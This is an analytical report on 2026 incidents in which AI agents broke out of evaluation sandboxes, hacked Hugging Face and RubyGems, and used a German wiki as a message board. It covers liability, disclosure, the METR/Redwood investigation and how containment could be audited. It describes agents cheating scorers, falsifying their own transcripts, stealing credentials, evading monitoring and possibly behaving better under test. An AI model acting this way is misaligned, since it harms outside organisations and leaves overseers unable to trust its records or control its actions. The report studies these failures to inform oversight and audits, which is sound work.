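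Joshua Saxe explains why staff might leave such tools unused. He spent four years at Meta, where he started the team that tested advanced models' hacking ability, and later co-founded a security company. He told the podcast ChinaTalk that training and evaluation teams across the industry are under great pressure to release models and are constantly aware of how their laboratory compares with rivals. People have worked sixty-hour weeks for years, he says, and the security of training runs resembles that of a "grad-student computer-science-lab". In his view, better sandboxing and people watching for misbehaviour would have stopped the incidents.

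Of the people who have publicly described this culture in such detail, Saxe is the best placed to know it, but he says he cannot speak directly about what happened inside the other laboratories. He also wrongly describes the Hugging Face intrusion as part of a training run, when it happened during an evaluation. His account is therefore better evidence about the pressure on such teams than about any particular decision. It also partly supports the resource explanation, because people who work sixty-hour weeks are short of time, even if their employer could have hired more people.

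Others think the main failure was in the models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that such an event had long been expected and that the world's best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent it. On this view, the weakness of the sandbox matters less than that the agents tried to escape it. OpenAI itself lists four kinds of misalignment that contributed: cheating for reward, persisting at apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals.

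Moody (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, expects that within six months advanced agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic that control can keep pace with the models' abilities, and think that additional money will achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

Both sides can be right about the Hugging Face intrusion. It required agents willing to break the rules and an environment that let them reach the internet, so fixing either could have prevented it. The two sides disagree more about what to fund next, and the answer depends on how quickly agents learn to defeat new restrictions. The alignment explanation also fits the incentive one, because a company in a hurry can neglect alignment as easily as sandboxing. OpenAI chose how to train its agents, and that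 training had sometimes rewarded them for probing their surroundings.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "rogue" for this reason. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on the environment and management's decisions, may end up building the company's defence for it. The warning about blame is fair, but investigators still have to study the agents' behaviour, because the right precautions depend on what agents tend to do.

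### Making developers pay

In the model, liability raises a firm's spending to the level that is best for everyone, but existing US law may not have this effect. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have been responsible even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. But the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. The main federal law against hacking applies to someone who "intentionally" enters a computer without permission, and Congress wrote it with human beings in mind.

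A victim would therefore probably have to prove negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Weil expects this to be difficult because nobody has settled what reasonable care requires when testing an advanced model, and the company holds most of the evidence. He thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but he doubts that this was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits of testing a less restricted model.

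Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI's August report gave a potential plaintiff better arguments by revealing that staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and had advised against stopping a run in June. The law professor Ryan Calo also expects later cases to be easier. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says that proving a company could have foreseen such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He thinks a criminal case would probably fail, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless.

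Weil favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage even if it took reasonable care. The law already applies this rule to people who keep wild animals. Its advantage is that a court need not decide how much containment was enough. Under negligence, a court that relied on industry custom could set the standard too low, and the UK institute described its own unrestricted setup as common practice among evaluators. If every firm in the model spends $14 million and a court accepts that as reasonable, no firm has a reason to spend $30 million.

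Strict liability still cannot make a firm pay more than it has. In the model, a contractor with $150 million to lose would spend about $18 million and accept a risk of nearly 7%, however much damage it might do to others. Compulsory insurance is one answer. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports that a panel in Washington discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the contractor's sandbox before offering cover. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that there may be nobody to insure or sue if an agent has no owner.

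Liability also depends on victims being willing to sue. Weil writes that Hugging Face did not face the usual practical obstacles, because OpenAI had identified itself, had described its own decisions and had the money to pay. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action for the time being, although he wanted a way to hold such companies accountable. If a company with this much evidence does not sue, the owner of a hobby website is even less likely to. This is a weakness in the White House's approach, which relies on lawsuits rather than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

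### The German wiki and RubyGems

A victim also has to know whom to sue. Two incidents from May and June 2026 show how long it can take to find out when the developer does not come forward.

On 24 May, agents began to post on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages on 2 June. According to Willison's timeline, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They used the site as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on their tasks and avoid human monitoring, and they copied pages as the moderator deleted them. They stopped on 22 June but returned briefly in early July.

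The public learned of this on 4 September from a report by outside researchers and Seetharaman and Satter's article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The article's sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion. Four people also said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted investigators who wanted to look more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

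Some OpenAI staff may have known much earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers found the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. If those visitors shut the agents down on 22 June, someone at OpenAI knew 74 days before the public did. But the run might have ended for another reason, and staff can know of an incident without telling the executives who decide what to publish. OpenAI has not said when it found out. It confirmed the incident only after the article appeared, described it as similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and said the industry lacked a standard for reporting such events.

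The attack on RubyGems began on 11 May or a few days earlier. Agents uploaded thousands of packages, ran their own code on the servers of a related documentation site and tried to steal users' keys through an unknown flaw. RubyGems has found no evidence that the thefts succeeded. Much of this effort went into collecting publicly available UK local government documents. At the time, a board member of the organisation behind RubyGems called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026).

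Outside researchers linked the attack to OpenAI on 11 September, four months later, and OpenAI confirmed the link. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never notified the community. OpenAI said its agents had used the platform to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", which describes the agents' goals but omits the attempted theft of keys.

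Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possibilities. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the other incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. No public evidence settles which is true. A failure to find the attack would fit the resource explanation, because OpenAI had an enormous quantity of records to search. But the researchers worked from public traces, and hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names or author fields, which weakens that defence. If OpenAI knew and stayed silent, its incentives are the better explanation.

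Late discovery weakens every penalty that depends on outsiders knowing who caused the damage. Suppose a firm in the model is liable for all damage, but outsiders identify it as the cause of only one in four failures. Its expected loss from a failure falls from $500 million to $200 million. It then spends about $21 million on containment instead of $30 million, and the risk of a failure rises from 2% to 5%.

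Liability could make this worse by giving companies a reason to hide their failures. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter's warning that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed. The obvious answer is to make reporting compulsory, and The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that Delangue also supports this.

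The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. In early September, the US had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI filed it before the press had the story, the legal duty led to a disclosure that OpenAI had not made voluntarily. But the Commission kept the report confidential, so the public and the owner of the affected site do not necessarily learn of an incident when a developer reports it.

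### Reputation, disclosure and pauses

One objection is that developers already have strong reasons to prevent breaches. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI delayed training, moved staff to security work, and came under investigation by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Mowshowitz argues in a later issue of thezvi that the industry has invested so little in alignment and oversight that this now hurts its profits. If he is right, a company that cared only about money should have spent more on both.

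This is a good reason to think developers' own losses are larger than they expected. But the objection holds only if the public finds out. A company that fears for its reputation can protect it by preventing an incident or by keeping one quiet, and OpenAI avoided any public damage to its reputation from the wiki and RubyGems incidents for months. The people who decide whether to stop a test may also feel a missed deadline much more directly than a decline in the company's reputation.

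Concern about its own losses can also lead a company to focus on protecting itself. Anthropic's security drive in April strengthened the systems whose failure would hurt it most but overlooked the outside tests that endangered other companies. Yet the drive began before Anthropic knew of any incident, so a developer can put security ahead of new features without a scandal forcing it to.

A related objection is that developers disclosed their failures voluntarily. Anthropic's July disclosure is the best example. The victims the company had reached had noticed nothing, so an organisation that cared only about its reputation could have stayed silent.

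The other disclosures are weaker evidence. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion after Hugging Face had published its own account and gone to the police. Journalists revealed the Meta and Google cases and the wiki. Two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the July intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. By mid-September, OpenAI was building a system for reporting such events and had used it to disclose six more. Volunteers were still finding new sites that OpenAI's agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

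OpenAI's two pauses in training were also voluntary, and they show that it will give up some speed for safety. But both came after serious incidents, when the company was already under public scrutiny and the benefits of a pause were easier to see. They are therefore weak evidence of how it weighed the same choice on 7 July, when almost nobody outside the company knew that anything was wrong. Mowshowitz welcomed the August pause but noted that OpenAI had not committed to stopping for long.

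### Misjudgement as a rival explanation

Perhaps the people in charge were wrong about what their models could do. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and that when it restarted its tests in July, the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". Someone who believed the repaired service was safe would have restarted the tests even without pressure to hurry.

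People with no model to sell made similar mistakes. The UK institute trusted its agents with an open connection. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they underestimated how quickly models' hacking ability could improve and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Since independent critics also misjudged the risk, a developer that says it made a mistake may be telling the truth.

But developers had plenty of warning. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Researchers had warned of such incidents for years, though people often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist (Fortune, 2026). A developer runs a hacking evaluation because it doesn't yet know how dangerous a model is, so it has a reason to prepare for a worse result than it expects.

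Nearly all the known misjudgements also saved time or money. If incentives had played no part, developers should sometimes have made the opposite mistake and isolated a harmless model too strictly. They may well have done so, but outsiders would rarely hear of it because too much caution does not cause a break-in. The pattern is therefore suggestive at best. Incentives can also cause misjudgement, because people who want a test to continue have less reason to look for evidence that it should stop.

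Misjudgement is least convincing as an explanation for OpenAI's silence. By late August, the company had called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" for the world and described in detail how agents used improvised message boards, so it could no longer have thought such behaviour was trivial. If its officials already knew about the wiki, as Seetharaman and Satter's sources claim, they kept quiet about an incident they knew was important.

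It is less clear whether incentives explain the decision to restart in July. If someone at OpenAI proposed a longer stop and managers refused because it would delay the tests, incentives are a better explanation than misjudgement. If nobody proposed a longer stop because everyone thought the repair was sufficient, misjudgement is the better explanation, although investigators would still have to ask why nobody had passed on what other staff had seen in May and June.

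## METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI: what one outside investigation could see

An investigator would have to question OpenAI's staff and read their messages to find out whether anyone there proposed a longer stop before the 7 July restart. OpenAI let three outside investigators into its offices in late July and August 2026, but asked them to study the agents.

### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They planned to spend two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues value that use at about $400,000.

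The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI had requested the last question. The others resembled questions in a proposal METR had published the day before. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the developer's work.

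The agreement left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training incidents in May and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later, so press accounts often describe an investigation of a single week. But the official period included both the decision on 27 June to let the run continue and the restart on 7 July. The investigation left out those decisions only because its list of questions did not cover them.

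The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run experiments like Anthropic's later reruns of Mythos 5.

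OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30 to be published. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and they changed some passages in response.

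### What they found

The figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack come from this investigation. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. This corrected a common account from early reports, which said the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test.

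OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI describes the same mistaken belief in its August blog post but still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

The instructions partly explain the agents' belief. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt. According to the outside report, the prompt's main condition was that agents had to use one particular flaw in the target software and would fail if they used another method.

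OpenAI had asked whether the test contributed, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that it did. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat, and they turned to Artifactory because they needed other versions of the software. This explains why the agents probed the package service so hard, but not why OpenAI relied on it so heavily.

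### Incomplete data

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

They then proposed a broader set of data that would show whether they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to continue with the data they had if the report could describe the gaps in it. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the broader set would take substantial time to assemble.

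During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much larger set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. These covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

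If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, it would have been based on less than a third of the activity, in transcripts chosen by OpenAI. OpenAI deserves credit for closing most of this gap, but it did so after the investigators had shown how large the gap was, and it could have declined.

The investigators estimate that about 10% of the agents' logs were missing from their transcripts. They attribute part of the loss to containers that reset during the test, but do not know why some other transcripts appear to stop early. Fortune (2026), in an article of 1 September, put the point too strongly when it asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve these logs.

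### Records the agents could change

The agents had also altered some of the records, leaving at least 7% of the transcripts with entries that did not match what the agent had done. The alterations were apparently aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but a human investigator reads the same transcripts.

An AI agent may falsify a log if it controls the machine that produces the log and expects to be judged by what the log shows. Investigators therefore cannot assume that such a log is accurate, as they usually can after an ordinary computer failure. They need a second record that the agent could not reach, such as a list of network connections kept on a separate system.

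As a partial substitute, Wijk and colleagues could compare the transcripts with the message board, but the agents had attacked the systems behind both. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents became administrators of the cluster it ran on. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages much, but cannot rule it out.

All the altered entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. More careful changes might have left no trace, but the investigators doubt that this happened on a large scale, because they would expect to have seen some attempts of middling skill as well. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning and often discussed the changes openly in it, an advantage that future investigators may not have.

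The same problem affects any developer that searches its own transcripts for past incidents. Anthropic's review of 481 million transcripts, for example, could find only what those transcripts recorded. There is no sign that agents had altered them, but a search of transcripts alone could easily miss such changes.

People can destroy evidence too. OpenAI's repair of Artifactory erased the first message board. Copying the server before the repair would have preserved the messages.

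### AI agents as readers

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each contained two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 72 years to read them all. The investigators had six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

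Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

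Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents it was judging, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that. The investigators think a careful human with enough time would have made few of the same mistakes, but they say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI.

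The cost of the analysis also makes independence harder. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 of computing and raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few nonprofits could pay that much for each incident, and a developer that provides the computing can withhold it.

### Was it independent?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to an air-crash investigation in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had only days to read the records. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised a similar concern in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and limited the investigators' access.

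Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want the US to have a federal investigator with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can compel evidence. In an article covered by Common Dreams, they say that everyone who examined the intrusion did so with OpenAI's consent, as far as they know.

Wijk and colleagues reply that early, voluntary access is valuable in itself. They arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, while the company was still working out what had happened. They received more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and they call the investigation "an excellent precedent". Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of what its agents were thinking. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate incidents at Anthropic, so the practice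 may be spreading.

Both sides have a point. OpenAI gave the investigators most of the data they needed to answer its seven questions, and nothing suggests that it changed their answers. But OpenAI's control mattered most before the work began, when it chose the questions. An investigator with legal powers could have traced the agents' messages to the staff who had seen them.

Outsiders with no access soon made progress on one of the excluded questions, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. According to The Next Web, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the agents' activity on the German wiki. They found it in late August by searching the public web.

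Unlike Irregular, METR does not depend on AI developers for its income, but its work does depend on good relationships with them and on being invited back. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

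The investigation also helped OpenAI answer its critics. When Representative Greg Casar asked about the incidents disclosed in July, the company cited the work by METR and Redwood, among other documents. Casar's office called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar also criticised the company's sandboxing and security practices, which the investigators had not been allowed to assess.

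### CrowdStrike and the unanswered question

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. That role was more relevant to why containment failed than anything METR and Redwood were asked to do.

But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, and OpenAI presented the results in its own report. A reviewer confirming a company's findings can catch factual errors, such as a wrong date or a missed intrusion, but is less likely to notice a question the company never asked. Although METR and Redwood had a narrower subject, they published under their own names and could tell readers what they had not seen.

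Neither arrangement gave the public an independent account of the staff's decisions. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The altered transcripts would matter less in an investigation of those decisions, which would rely mainly on alert records, staff messages and interviews. This evidence could show whether the responders on 27 June lacked the expertise to understand what they had found, feared the consequences of stopping the test, or thought it was safe to continue. Even an accurate description of the agents' behaviour would not show which of these explanations was right.

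In late August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response. Government lawyers may obtain some of the same records without OpenAI's consent. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general had asked the company for more details that month, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena.

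## What an audit of containment could establish

In a containment audit, people who do not answer to the developer examine its containment. They should investigate both whether the containment works and why it failed, which require different evidence. For example, a subpoena may bring out the messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged in June and July 2026, but those messages cannot show whether the company's sandboxes work now.

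| Examination | Access the auditor needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Network diagrams, rules, lists of services and credentials | Which barriers should exist, and which depend on the same part | That anyone built them or kept them working |
| Configuration check | Permission to run commands inside the live environment | Which barriers work on the day of the check | That they will work next week, or against an unknown flaw |
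| Adversarial testing | The environment, the model, computing capacity and time | That a way out exists, or that a given effort found none | That no way out exists |
| Log review | Full transcripts, and network records the agent could not alter | That particular events happened | That nothing else happened |
| Examination of decisions | Staff messages, budgets, alert records and interviews | Who knew of a weakness and what they chose to do | That the sandbox is secure |

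### Reviewing the design

A design review could have caught OpenAI's main weakness before July without any hacking. An accurate diagram of the test environment would have shown that only one package service separated the agents from the internet, and a list of credentials would have shown that many jobs shared the same one.

Comparing designs is harder, because developers use the word "sandbox" for very different things. In October 2026, TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the head of the software vendor Coder, recommended a scoring scheme that it described as close to a standard definition. The scheme comes from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a blog post and set of files published in March. Its author labelled it version 1.0 and said it was awaiting review by other specialists.

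The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, limits on resources such as memory, file access, network access, credentials, control over what actions the agent takes, and records of what it did. Each layer gets a score for strength from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the agent's programs can simply ignore it.
- 2: software enforces it, but an operator could change the settings.
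- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nothing can undo it once it is in place.
- 4: the thing that needs protection is not in the sandbox at all.

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how fine the control is, from a plain on/off switch to separate rules for each file or service. E2B, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines, gets 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secret it receives. The author says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security. The UK institute's July test had the first two of these features. Its virtual machines held, but its agents attacked people over an open connection.

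Scores like these replace a vague word with checkable claims, but they do not measure safety. TechRadar gives the network layer in OpenAI's tests a 2. Under the taxonomy's rules, data theft counts as "addressed" if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so the network layer would have met that threshold even though the agents got through it. A small virtual machine scores 4 for isolation, yet OpenAI's agents broke out of hardened virtual machines before the October restart.

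The advice on combining products is also too optimistic. An operator who stacks two products is supposed to take the higher score at each layer, but that is correct only if the stronger product covers every route that the weaker one covers. If one product filters web traffic strictly and the other filters email loosely, the agent can use email. The scores also do not record whether two layers depend on the same credential. A shared credential can remove most of the benefit of having two layers.

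TechRadar tried to score OpenAI's environment from public information and mostly failed. It found nothing about resource limits or file access, and only the phrase "highly isolated", from OpenAI's July statement, about the code itself. The August technical report describes containers, which would probably score 3. TechRadar also inferred weak credential handling from the stolen Hugging Face credentials, but the agents found those on public websites. OpenAI's shared package-service credential is better evidence for the same low score. An auditor with the internal documents would not have to guess, although TechRadar reports that nearly every score in the taxonomy's own collection also came from reading documentation instead of testing the product.

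The scheme leaves out what happens after containment fails. TechRadar points out that it has no score for shutting an agent down, and that it rates the quality of logs but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. OpenAI's slow shutdown in September, which followed a quick alert, would not have affected the company's score.

### Checking the configuration

In its documentation on deploying agents, Anthropic rates the isolation of virtual machines and gVisor as excellent "with correct setup" and says the strength of ordinary containers depends on the setup. Reviewers who examine only the design have to assume the setup is correct. In Irregular's tests, the documents might have described an offline environment, and only a check from inside a running container would have found the internet connection.

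The auditor makes this check from the agent's position, with the agent's credentials, and tests whether a program inside the sandbox can load a public web page, read a file it should not see, or leave a message that a program in another sandbox can read. The last test would have exposed the opening for OpenAI's first message board, since the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to create it. Most of the tests have yes-or-no results, so a developer can automate them and an outsider can repeat them.

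If the auditor cannot check every environment, a random sample will find a common mistake but probably miss a rare one. Suppose 5% of a developer's several thousand environments are open to the internet by accident. A random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 in 1,000 is open, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance, and it would be simpler to check them all.

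The auditor also needs a complete list of environments to sample from. Anthropic's security drive in April overlooked evaluations that outside partners ran, so a list of the systems it covered would have left out the ones that were open. Contractor invoices and records of which accounts can access unreleased models could help an auditor find environments the security team has forgotten.

A clean result goes out of date quickly, so Anthropic's new rule that partners must check before every evaluation makes more sense than an annual visit. The auditor then has to confirm that the checks ran, that they would have detected an open connection, and that someone stopped the evaluation when a check failed.

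### Testing by attack

No configuration check would have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. Somebody has to attack the environment to find flaws like those. One escape proves that a way out exists. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the security company's attacking agents has ever left its sandbox, which has seven layers of control. A record without escapes is harder to interpret, and means little until the reader knows how many tests it covers and how hard the agents tried.

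Suppose the tests are independent and each has the same chance p of ending in an escape. The chance of no escapes in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. If no escapes occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher p would make a clean record even less likely. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and at that rate, that many runs would produce about 141 escapes. The true rate may be zero, but 3,000 clean tests are too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

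Anthropic found that agents had attacked real organisations in six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Those agents had an open connection and did not need to escape, but the figure shows how rare a serious event can be. A tester would need about 70,500 clean tests to exclude a rate that high. At three hours per test, with 1,000 running at once, the tests would take about nine days. A large developer could run them, but an outside auditor would probably have to use the developer's computing capacity.

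These calculations understate the possible failure rate because the tests are rarely independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same scenario. Suppose a tester runs 100 tests in each of 30 environments, 3,000 in total. If the main danger is a badly configured environment, the 100 runs in each one are nearly the same test repeated, so the tester has effectively examined only 30 cases. If all 30 environments are clean, the upper bound is still about 9.5% of environments.

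The rate also depends on what the agents can learn from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A tester who runs agents one at a time would not see this. A change to the network can also invalidate earlier results.

Tests can also understate the danger when they differ from real use. OpenAI's agents probed their sandboxes most when their tasks were impossible, so a tester who sets only solvable tasks would record few attempts and conclude that the sandbox is strong. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic has seen Claude identify the benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of attempts will be too low.

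An auditor can reduce these problems by including impossible tasks, long time limits and groups of agents, and by telling some agents to escape. Telling agents to escape shows how much skill and effort an escape takes, but not how often an agent would escape in ordinary work. Knowing the skill and effort required is more useful for deciding whether a sandbox is strong enough for a particular model.

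People can attack a system too. According to METR's *Updates*, one of METR's employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities; the results were published in March 2026. In the three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same. Both exercises tested monitoring, not the sandbox itself, but they are good evidence that one or two outsiders can quickly find weaknesses a developer has missed.

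Neither exercise could show how many weaknesses remained. A developer could roughly estimate this by secretly planting some before the test. If the testers find eight of ten planted weaknesses and no others, that is reasonable evidence that few others of similar difficulty remain. If they find only two of the ten, finding no others is very weak evidence. The method can't estimate how many flaws remain that are much harder to find than the planted ones, such as the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

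### Reading the logs

Testing can only estimate what an agent might do, but an auditor can use logs to establish that it contacted a certain server at a certain time, provided the agent could not change the logs. In a post of 6 October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

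A search of the logs also finds mainly what the searchers thought to look for. In October, Anthropic reported more cases of Claude doing unintended things on other organisations' websites. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report, describes two of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a police website to submit a false tip about a murder, and other agents filled in 20 visa applications on the US State Department's site, all incomplete. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones and said the actual consequences were minimal. Anyone can submit such forms, so a search for stolen passwords or broken defences would miss both cases.

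Even a complete and accurate log may not explain why an agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that a harmful action does not prove that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a harmless reason. The right fix depends on the reason. A simple text filter may be enough if the model misunderstood its task, but a model that meant to get around a restriction will also get around the filter. The post calls the necessary follow-up work "model forensics".

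Anthropic did such work when it reran Mythos 5 with edited evidence. This required access to the model itself, which METR and Redwood did not have at OpenAI.

### Examining decisions

Agents' logs don't record why OpenAI's responders let a run continue on 27 June. The resource and incentive explanations often predict the same outcome, such as a test without monitoring, but different patterns in a company's own records.

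| Record | Pattern if resources were the limit | Pattern if incentives were the cause | What would fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused budget requests | Managers also refused research requests of similar size | Managers approved the research requests and cited release dates when refusing security | A refusal considered alone |
| Vacancies | Security posts stayed open for months at competitive pay | The company created few posts, or paid less than for research | A small team |
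| Patch backlogs | The most difficult repairs waited longest | Repairs that would interrupt research waited longest | A long backlog |
| Time from alert to action | The delay came before anyone understood the alert | The delay came after someone understood it | A long total delay |
| Who could stop a run | Responders had the authority but lacked time or expertise | Responders needed consent from people who wanted the results | A run that continued |
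| Overrides of security rules | They rose when security staff were overloaded | They rose before releases | A rise when a release overloaded the staff |
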